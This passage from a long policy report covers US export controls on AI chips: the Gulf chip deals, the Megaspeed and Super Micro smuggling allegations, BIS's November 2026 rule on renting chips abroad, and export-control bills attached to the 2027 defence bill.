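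Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS gave them no stated role in these decisions. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about companies like G42. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

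### Construction during the war with Iran

The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster expected to cost $30 billion. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026) reported the milestone in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026. The buildings could hold about 90,000 B300s.

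The rest of the campus may differ greatly from the original plan. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

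Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project. Four of them expected a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus, possibly with some buildings underground and with air defences. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region "have not changed", according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026).

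Saudi Arabia's Humain is also expanding. In October 2026 it announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The 84 megawatts could power about 38,000 Nvidia B300 chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf states negotiated with Washington directly. The American AI Exports Program starts from the seller's side. Trump created it on 23 July 2025 with the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The "stack" is the set of products a customer needs to use AI. Under the order, a group of companies, or consortium, must offer a "full-stack" package with five parts:

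- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security measures for the models and systems;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming.

A consortium applies to the Commerce Department after a public call for proposals. It must name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help it wants. It must also state how much of the hardware comes from American factories. The Commerce Department evaluates the proposals with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. Selected proposals become "priority AI export packages".

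A group of agencies led by the Secretary of State coordinates the financing. The Export-Import Bank can make or guarantee loans. The Development Finance Corporation can buy shares in a project or insure it against political risks. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. Trump's order created no new fund, so each agency must work within its existing budget and rules.

Every package must also comply with the export controls, so selection does not replace an export licence. A consortium could win a federal loan for a data centre in Saudi Arabia and still have to wait for BIS to approve the chips.

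In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked companies for comments on how the programme should work. It approved the chips for G42 and Humain the following month, so those sales did not depend on the programme. Gulf buyers have little need for federal loans, but the loans could matter more in poorer countries, where Chinese suppliers often bring financing from state banks. A full package may not suit some customers there, if they only want cheap cloud services or already use an open Chinese model.

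The State Department leads a related effort called Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan and other countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. Membership does not guarantee chips. Qatar waited ten months for its chip agreement, and the UAE had to negotiate its licence exemption separately.

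### What the United States gains

Supporters of the chip deals and the export program want American companies to win foreign markets before Chinese suppliers do. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips and American cloud services will find it expensive to switch later. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy" and argues that clear security standards will encourage emerging markets to choose American technology.

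The risk of losing the Gulf to China is small now, because Huawei's expected output for 2026 is only about half of what the preliminary UAE agreement would allow in one year. The risk is greater with smaller buyers that could manage with fewer chips, and in the 2030s, when Huawei may have some to spare.

Washington has already gained some influence. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. At the time, it needed American licences for every large order. Now that G42 can buy chips without a licence, Washington has less to offer in return for further concessions, although the April 2027 deadline preserves some of its leverage. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says it is unclear what the United States received for relaxing the controls.

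The administration defends the deals partly by pointing to Gulf investment. In the July rule, BIS cited more than $1 trillion of direct investment from the UAE. Official statistics have put the stock of such investment in the tens of billions, so the larger figure probably includes other holdings or future spending. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), listed data centres, energy and chip factories among the country's American investments. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing a part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. American AI companies need capital on that scale, but Gulf funds might have invested without the chip deals, because they also expect to make money.

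### Diversion, Chinese customers and authoritarian governments

Critics worry that chips sent to the Gulf will help China, most simply by being smuggled out. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied in May 2025 that inspectors could visit a data centre and count the racks, which weigh about two tons each. Counting racks is a good check at a large campus run by Microsoft or Oracle. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But the UAE is a major trading hub, and chips are harder to track before an operator installs them.

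Counting racks cannot show who is using the chips. A Chinese company could rent capacity through a subsidiary or an intermediary while the hardware stayed in Abu Dhabi. To prevent this, the operator must check its customers and keep reliable records that officials can inspect. An American operator has more to lose from a violation, because prosecutors can reach its managers and most of its assets. The case for trusting G42 depends more on terms that outsiders cannot read. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new export status would improve AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate".

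The chips could also strengthen the Gulf governments. None of the three countries holds competitive national elections, and all restrict political opposition. Powerful AI could help them monitor citizens or build weapons. The promise to reserve the Abu Dhabi campus for American and approved cloud companies offers some protection, but the July rule weakens it by giving the UAE's agencies and armed forces direct access to chips. The administration points to decades of military cooperation with the UAE, especially against Iran. This is a reason to trust the government as an ally, but it doesn't show that the government will use AI well at home.

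### Accusations of favouritism

The rule also benefits people who have done business with Trump's family. BIS said it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, and gave no reason for naming it. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had also secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty.

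The White House has denied that Trump's business interests influence his policy. The policy has other plausible motives. The UAE is a military partner, eight American companies received the same access as G42, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar have obtained chips through their own agreements, but none of this explains the special treatment of MGX. Regular review by the Defense and Energy departments would make it easier to show that officials had judged a buyer on security grounds, but BIS left both departments out of the process for adding companies to the list.

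### Whether scarce power pushes data centres abroad

Supporters of the Gulf deals also argue that American companies need sites elsewhere because the United States cannot connect data centres to electricity fast enough. Their argument concerns the price of electricity as well as the delay.

Electricity is cheaper in the Gulf than in the United States. Saudi Arabia's standard industrial tariff has long been 4.8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while American industrial customers paid an average of 8 to 9 cents in 2025. At a difference of 3.7 cents, a one-gigawatt site running all year would save about $325 million. Extra cooling in the Gulf's summer heat would reduce the saving.

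That is only about one per cent of the $30 billion that Stargate UAE will cost. To earn that back over ten years, its owners would need $3 billion a year after running costs, so a six-week delay would cost them about as much as they would save on electricity in a year. Developers have good reason to pay more for power they can get sooner.

Building in the Gulf has been faster than on the most congested American grids, but not faster than at the best American sites. In 2024 Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that some large data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection. In Abilene, Texas, by contrast, the first buildings of a Stargate site were in use by September 2025, about 15 months after construction began in June 2024. In Abu Dhabi, the first two buildings were finished nearly 19 months after the campus was unveiled, and G42 still has to test them.

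The UAE's government can speed up construction because it controls much of the land and the power companies, but it would still have to build a lot of generating capacity. A five-gigawatt campus running at full load would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the output of the Barakah nuclear plant, which supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. The first 200 megawatts are weak evidence of how quickly the UAE could supply the other 4,800.

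Gulf sites add to American capacity if data centres in the United States have chips waiting for electricity, because chips sent to Abu Dhabi can be used sooner. If chips are scarcer than power, each one installed there is one that an American site could have used. Nvidia's supply appears tight, which suggests that Gulf sites replace some capacity elsewhere, though not necessarily in the United States. The quantities are modest so far, and even 500,000 chips a year would be about 8 per cent of the number Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

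BIS said that the UAE's access to chips would not compromise the "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it included no test of this in the July rule, whereas exporters selling H200s to China must show that they are not delaying American orders. The UAE's promise to finance equally large data centres in the United States would help if money were the main obstacle, but where electricity is the obstacle, those data centres would join the same queue for grid connections as other projects.

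Ownership matters as well as location. When an American company rents capacity in Saudi Arabia, as Humain's unnamed customer plans to do, it can serve users in the region from there and keep its chips in the United States for other work. The US government gains less than the company does, because it has less control over a foreign site in a crisis. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months after the Iranian attacks of March 2026.

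## The Megaspeed case and the remote-access rule of November 2026

The security terms in the Gulf chip deals work only if buyers keep their promises after the chips arrive, and American prosecutors allege that some buyers in Southeast Asia broke theirs. On 8 December 2026 they accused a Chinese executive of diverting Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Three weeks earlier, BIS had issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them.

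### How restricted chips reach China

Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks legal. A company in a country that can buy chips freely orders servers in its own name and tells the manufacturer that it will use them itself. It then ships them to China, often under a false description, and BIS may never learn of this second shipment.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025. The higher medians from Zakaria and Epoch AI cover several years and are measured in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip counts as more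 than one.

Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of this trade. In November 2025, they charged four people in Florida over a scheme that allegedly sent about 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China. A month later, they announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,300 chips.

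In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case against three men tied to Super Micro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and they allege that the men deceived its compliance staff.

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had an unnamed Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, and at least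 $510 million worth of servers reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

If a server with eight chips cost between $300,000 and $500,000, the $510 million would have bought roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips, and the full $2.5 billion would have bought 40,000 to 67,000. If the more expensive servers are counted as Blackwell models, the larger purchase equals 67,000 to 91,000 H100s, or 15 to 20 per cent of Zakaria's median for all smuggling. Prosecutors have not said that every server went to China, so this is an upper limit for the alleged scheme.

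The defendants also allegedly placed thousands of non-working copies of the servers in warehouses to fool the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the copies.

This allegation weakens the argument that inspectors can protect chips in the Gulf by counting racks. An inspector also has to see the servers running, or obtain data from the chips themselves. That is easier at a working data centre, where fake servers would draw no power, than in a warehouse. Keeping expensive servers in a warehouse is itself suspicious, because the owner earns nothing from them until they are running.

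BIS has few people to make such visits. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff, a budget of about $191 million, and a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, which is still less than half the value of the servers that allegedly reached China in those few weeks of 2025. BIS therefore relies heavily on manufacturers to check their customers, but in the Super Micro case prosecutors accuse a member of the manufacturer's board.

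### Buying through subsidiaries and renting abroad

Chinese companies have also been able to use restricted chips outside China without smuggling. Their foreign subsidiaries could often buy the chips directly until November 2023, when BIS began to require a licence. BIS confirmed this requirement in guidance in May 2026. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company therefore needs a licence to receive H100s, even for a data centre in Malaysia.

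The requirement did not stop the Chinese parent from renting the same chips. An independent Singapore company could buy them, install them in the same Malaysian building and rent all of them to the parent. BIS did not consider this an export, because the chips stayed where they were while the customer sent data and received results over a network. BIS reasoned similarly about software. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

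This position spared cloud companies from seeking a licence for each foreign customer, and it suited a law written for goods and technical information. It suits AI training less well, because a developer who rents chips for three months can download the finished model and then no longer needs those chips.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to other companies at least half owned by them, which would have made it harder for them to buy through affiliates. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For advanced chips, the headquarters test still covers affiliates with a Chinese ultimate parent, but the seller has to find out who that parent is.

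### Megaspeed's purchases and Huang's resignation

Megaspeed separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and soon became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. Two months later, Bloomberg put its purchases at at least $4.6 billion. American officials and Singapore's police were investigating the company by then. Megaspeed said it had followed the law, and Nvidia said its own visits had found a small commercial cloud business that the rules allowed.

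Megaspeed could legally rent chips to Chinese customers at the time, so its purchases alone were not evidence of a crime. Investigators needed to know whether any chips had left its data centres and who ultimately controlled the company. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers would have needed licences from November 2023, even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia.

The investigation became a national scandal in November 2026 because of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. She had had an affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. US intelligence officials had flagged her as a potential Chinese spy, according to Gooding, in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows*. Jensen Huang resigned in the second week of the month.

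Nvidia's chair first said that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Within days, on 23 November, the board reinstated him as president, chief executive and a director. Nvidia said that senior US government officials had given the board information, and that it was therefore confident his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Huang was still chief executive on 8 December.

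### What prosecutors charge and what Huang denies

The indictment of 8 December adds one defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that Shao, a Chinese citizen, used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Viviani (2026) reported in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* that one of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

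The other two defendants are Liaw, who is awaiting trial, and Chang. Chang and Shao remain fugitives. All three defendants are presumed innocent. Sun, the broker charged in March, is not a defendant in this indictment, and neither are Megaspeed, Nvidia, Jensen Huang or Alice Huang. In March, prosecutors attributed the $2.5 billion in spending to a company they did not name, so the charges do not establish that Megaspeed spent it.

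The espionage claims come from intelligence officials and news reports, and no court has tested them. Gooding cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed executives besides Alice Huang had kept in contact with China's main spy agency. The Justice Department is investigating Huang, according to a video linked from CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*.

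Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, five days before prosecutors announced the new charges. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he admitted to affairs that had "brought turmoil to the company" and said he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. He denied ever giving Alice Huang confidential information. He said he had not believed she was a spy, and that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her.

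Huang said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He did not say that no diversion had happened, and he promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

Under the export regulations, a seller has "knowledge" of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer this awareness if the seller deliberately ignored or avoided the evidence. Investigators will therefore want to know what warnings Nvidia's staff received about Megaspeed and how they responded, as well as what Huang personally believed.

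At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego said that spies try to influence people as well as collect secrets, and that Jensen Huang had been seeing Alice Huang while lobbying Congress, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Jensen Huang's denial that he shared information does not address the concern about influence. But Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to seek sales to China, so his lobbying is weak evidence that anyone influenced him.

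Huang told the senators that Nvidia was creating the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The company has also developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. A system that could confirm where a chip was running would be more useful than a count of boxes, and Congress is considering whether to require location checks.

### How BIS brought rented chips under export control

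BIS released the remote-access rule on 15 November, while Huang was out of office, and it took effect four days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. But lawyers had been expecting such a rule for some time, and it deals with renting, whereas the December indictment concerns servers that allegedly went to China.

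The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to certain data centres anywhere in the world. It applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule covers AI chips, computers that contain them and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

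BIS attached the requirement to the supply of the chip, which it already controlled, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. The regulations also treat a change in a chip's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if the chip does not move. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later switches them to Chinese customers, it may need a licence for that change. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty can fall on the operator even if it had no part in the original export.

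A foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into its own servers. The regulations normally exempt some foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American parts, but BIS removed that exemption for these uses.

Suppliers have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The legal standard is still knowledge, with the broad meaning described above. A seller that ships 5,000 chips to a new company whose only apparent customer is Chinese would risk breaking the rule if it didn't ask who will use them. A seller that asks, receives convincing forged contracts and has no reason to doubt them may not have broken the rule.

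### How much computing power Chinese companies can still rent

The number of chips that fit within the 12 million TPP threshold depends on their type. The B200, an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within 12 million TPP | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 1.1 megawatts |
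| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 0.7 megawatts |
| B300 | about 56,000 | about 214 | 0.5 megawatts |

The power figures include the rest of the server and 10 per cent for cooling and power conversion. The threshold is fixed, so as chips improve it will cover smaller and smaller sites unless BIS raises it.

A cluster of 757 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 757 chips could complete in about five months if they worked as efficiently. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from training the largest models at one rented site without a licence, but still allows it to train one comparable to a leading open model of late 2024.

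The limit applies to all customers from China and the other listed countries together. If one Chinese company rents 500 H100s at a site and another rents 400, their combined 14.2 million TPP exceeds it.

BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as one system. Suppose an operator has 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia, all for Chinese customers. Each site alone is under the threshold, but if the operator runs them as one system, their total of 15.8 million TPP is over it.

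An operator can therefore reduce the rule's effect by dividing its business. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest. Small, unconnected sites are poorly suited to training a large model, but they work well for answering users' questions because each site can run its own copy of the model.

Splitting chips among unconnected sites would not keep most of the capacity that Chinese companies rent today outside the rule. Operators would have to spread the 1,026,000 H100-equivalents in Zakaria's estimate over more than 1,350 such sites to stay below the threshold. Large data centres will need licences to receive more chips for these customers, unless an exception applies.

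### The 90-day deadline and the exception for recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue the service without one, they may "face future export restrictions".

This wording probably reflects a limit on BIS's authority. A data centre that received its chips before November and keeps the same Chinese customers is not importing anything or changing the chips' use. BIS may find it hard to call the continued service an export, but it can threaten to stop the operator from buying more chips. That threat is serious for a company that plans to expand, but less so for one that has no plans to buy American chips again.

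BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, saying they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption protects a large and ordinary business use for which companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, need many chips.

It may also be the hardest part of the rule to enforce. Chips that run video recommendations during the day can train a language model at night. An operator can measure a customer's electricity use and network traffic but may not be able to identify the customer's software. Contracts can forbid other uses, and unusually heavy traffic between chips may suggest a large training run, but neither proves what the customer is doing.

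A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

### Licences for five countries

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips. A Malaysian hospital that wants to buy H100s for its own research needs a licence even if it has no Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in the US and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

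The country licences and the remote-access test can both apply. These examples assume that the supplier knows the customers and is selling 1,000 H100s:

| Buyer and use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company serving Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia serving Malaysian customers | No, but the supplier must report the sale |
| The same American company renting all the chips to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because it exceeds 12 million TPP |
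| A Polish company renting 500 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer | No, because 500 H100s provide 7.9 million TPP |
| A Polish company renting all the chips to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No, because of the exception |

The country licences make up for a weakness in the knowledge test, under which a seller deceived by a smuggler may have no reason to contact BIS. A country licence lets officials see each order before it ships and ask who owns the buyer and whether it has a building with enough power. If the Southeast Asian buyer in the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case was based in one of the listed countries, it would have had to convince officials as well as the manufacturer.

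The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion by downgrading them in the export-control system, seeking restrictions on their imports or blacklisting companies there.

### Limits on foreign chip designers

BIS also tightened its controls on chips that contract factories make for foreign companies. Huawei had obtained millions of dies from TSMC, so in January 2025 BIS told contract factories to presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a restricted AI chip. A factory could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the chip's designer, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, and a leading smartphone chip has about 20 billion.

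The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a place to which AI chips cannot be sent without a licence. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips through a small design firm in another country. The rule may also delay ordinary products. For example, a start-up in Singapore that BIS has not already approved could have to satisfy BIS that the camera processor it is designing is not an AI chip.

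### Objections to the rule

BIS chose the five countries because it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion there, but the choice is open to question. Several smuggling investigations have involved Singapore and Malaysia. Brazil is far from the usual smuggling routes, but TikTok plans a very large data centre there, which may have influenced the decision. Taiwan is not on the list, even though servers in the Super Micro case allegedly passed through it. A licence requirement for Taiwan would have disrupted the factories that make most of Nvidia's chips.

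Chinese companies can also rent capacity elsewhere. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Japan through a local company. The 12 million TPP limit also applies in Japan, which narrows the gap left by the choice of five countries. But Japan is not covered by the licence review that would let BIS examine an order when the seller knows of no Chinese customer.

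A stronger objection is that the rule is hard to enforce. BIS now has to review orders from five more countries, assess rental agreements around the world and judge whether distant data centres form one system. It already had too few staff to inspect many buyers. BIS can leave much of the work to American cloud companies and chip suppliers, which have much to lose from a violation. Small foreign operators have less to lose and may be the most willing to accept a questionable customer.

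The way the rule was made has added to these doubts. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Treasury has long experience of tracing hidden ownership for financial sanctions, which is useful here. But BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text its own specialists did not write, and companies could not comment on it before it took effect.

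Data-centre operators will lose Chinese business. If customers continuously rented all the capacity in Zakaria's estimate, it would bring in about $18 billion a year at an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The actual loss should be much smaller, because BIS exempts recommender systems and smaller services and may grant some licences. Chips are also scarce enough that many operators could find other customers. Operators that built for one Chinese tenant in a remote location will find it harder to replace that tenant.

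Critics also fear that Chinese companies will turn to Huawei. Huawei cannot replace the rented capacity soon, because its expected output for 2026 is smaller and most of that already has buyers in China. The more immediate danger is increased smuggling, because companies that lose their rented chips have fewer legal ways to replace them now that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China.

In the rule, BIS also made claims about data centres that had served Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster call these claims "significant but contestable". Operators can answer that they planned their businesses around BIS's earlier opinions on renting. This answer is strongest for an independent company that rented ordinary cloud services to many customers. It is weaker for one that bought chips for a single Chinese company and gave that company control of the site, because BIS could argue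 that the Chinese company was the real recipient.

The dispute matters because an operator that applies for a licence by 17 February has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers. If BIS considers the earlier service illegal, it could use the application to build a case against the operator. A promise not to penalise companies that relied on the old opinions in good faith would encourage more of them to apply. BIS could add such a promise after public comments close on 19 January, four weeks before the deadline.

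## Export-control bills in the 2027 defence bill

BIS could withdraw the remote-access rule as quickly as it issued it. Many members of Congress want limits that only Congress can lift. Negotiators have put three measures into the annual defence bill for 2027. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales, the Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are, and the Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. The bill's text came out on 8 December 2026, and neither chamber had voted on it by the next day.

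### The Gain AI Act of 2025

A year earlier, Congress came close to limiting chip sales. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (Gain AI) Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, led the effort, and the Senate included the measure in the defence bill it passed in October 2025.

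The Gain AI Act gave American companies priority over Chinese buyers but did not ban any sale outright. If American companies want every chip Nvidia can make, however, that priority leaves none for China. The effect would have depended on the chip. Few American companies would have wanted the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, but many would have taken H200s.

Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve others. It led a lobbying campaign against the act with the White House's support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, within days of President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip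 Sales to China*.

Part of the idea survived in BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which required exporters to show that they were not delaying American orders. But BIS can drop that condition at any time, and American buyers have no right to be offered the chips first.

### Why Congress wants a law, and why it uses the defence bill

The administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times without a vote in Congress, partly to bargain with Beijing in trade talks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, argued in September 2026 that Congress should set the policy by legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A president cannot lift a statutory restriction as part of a trade deal unless Congress has given him the power to waive it.

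A law is also harder to correct than a regulation. BIS needed a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the H800, and Congress might have needed longer. Nvidia releases new chips about once a year, so a technical limit in a statute can soon become outdated. The 2027 bill partly avoids this problem by letting BIS write some of the detailed rules.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three bills with broad support. The votes were 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act and 36 to 8 for the Match Act, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs the bills. But a bill that wins a committee vote may never reach the Senate floor, where time is scarce and a minority can block most legislation.

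Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members attach other measures to it, as they did with the 2018 export-control law. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the bill one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. A president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

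The defence bill also gives a few people great influence, because senior members negotiate the final text in private. The three measures needed one last approval, from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before his committee questioned Jensen Huang about Megaspeed.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would bar chipmakers from selling anything as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and certain other countries for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times. If Trump signs the bill in late December 2026, the ban will last until at least June 2028.

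BIS already presumes that it will deny export licences for these chips because they exceed the limits in its January rule. The ban would change little at first, but the administration could no longer offer Blackwell chips in a trade deal. A performance-based limit would probably not cover weaker products such as the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered in large numbers.

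According to Faisal, H200 sales would remain possible, but Congress would have 30 days to block licences for advanced chips below the Blackwell level. American Compass adds that the act would require that such sales not benefit an adversary's military or reduce the supply of chips and computing power in the United States. The second condition resembles the aim of the Gain AI Act.

The review would follow the model of arms exports, where the government has to notify Congress of large sales before they go ahead and members can try to stop them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, asked Congress to treat sales of advanced AI chips like foreign military sales.

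Congressional resolutions to block executive decisions rarely succeed. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a law. To block a chip licence, both chambers would normally have to pass a resolution within 30 days, and the president could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto. In 2019 it passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

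The review would therefore mainly inform Congress earlier. The public learned which Chinese companies BIS had cleared to buy H200s only when Brian Mast released the licensing records in November. With 30 days' notice, members could question officials about a sale to Tencent or Alibaba before any chips shipped. The delay would also make American chips less attractive to Chinese buyers, who already cannot be sure that either government will allow a delivery.

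The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The November rule gives BIS little direct power over data centres that already have their chips. A law that covers chip rental could close that gap, and would make it harder for a later administration to return to the old position that renting out a chip is not an export.

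### The Chip Security Act

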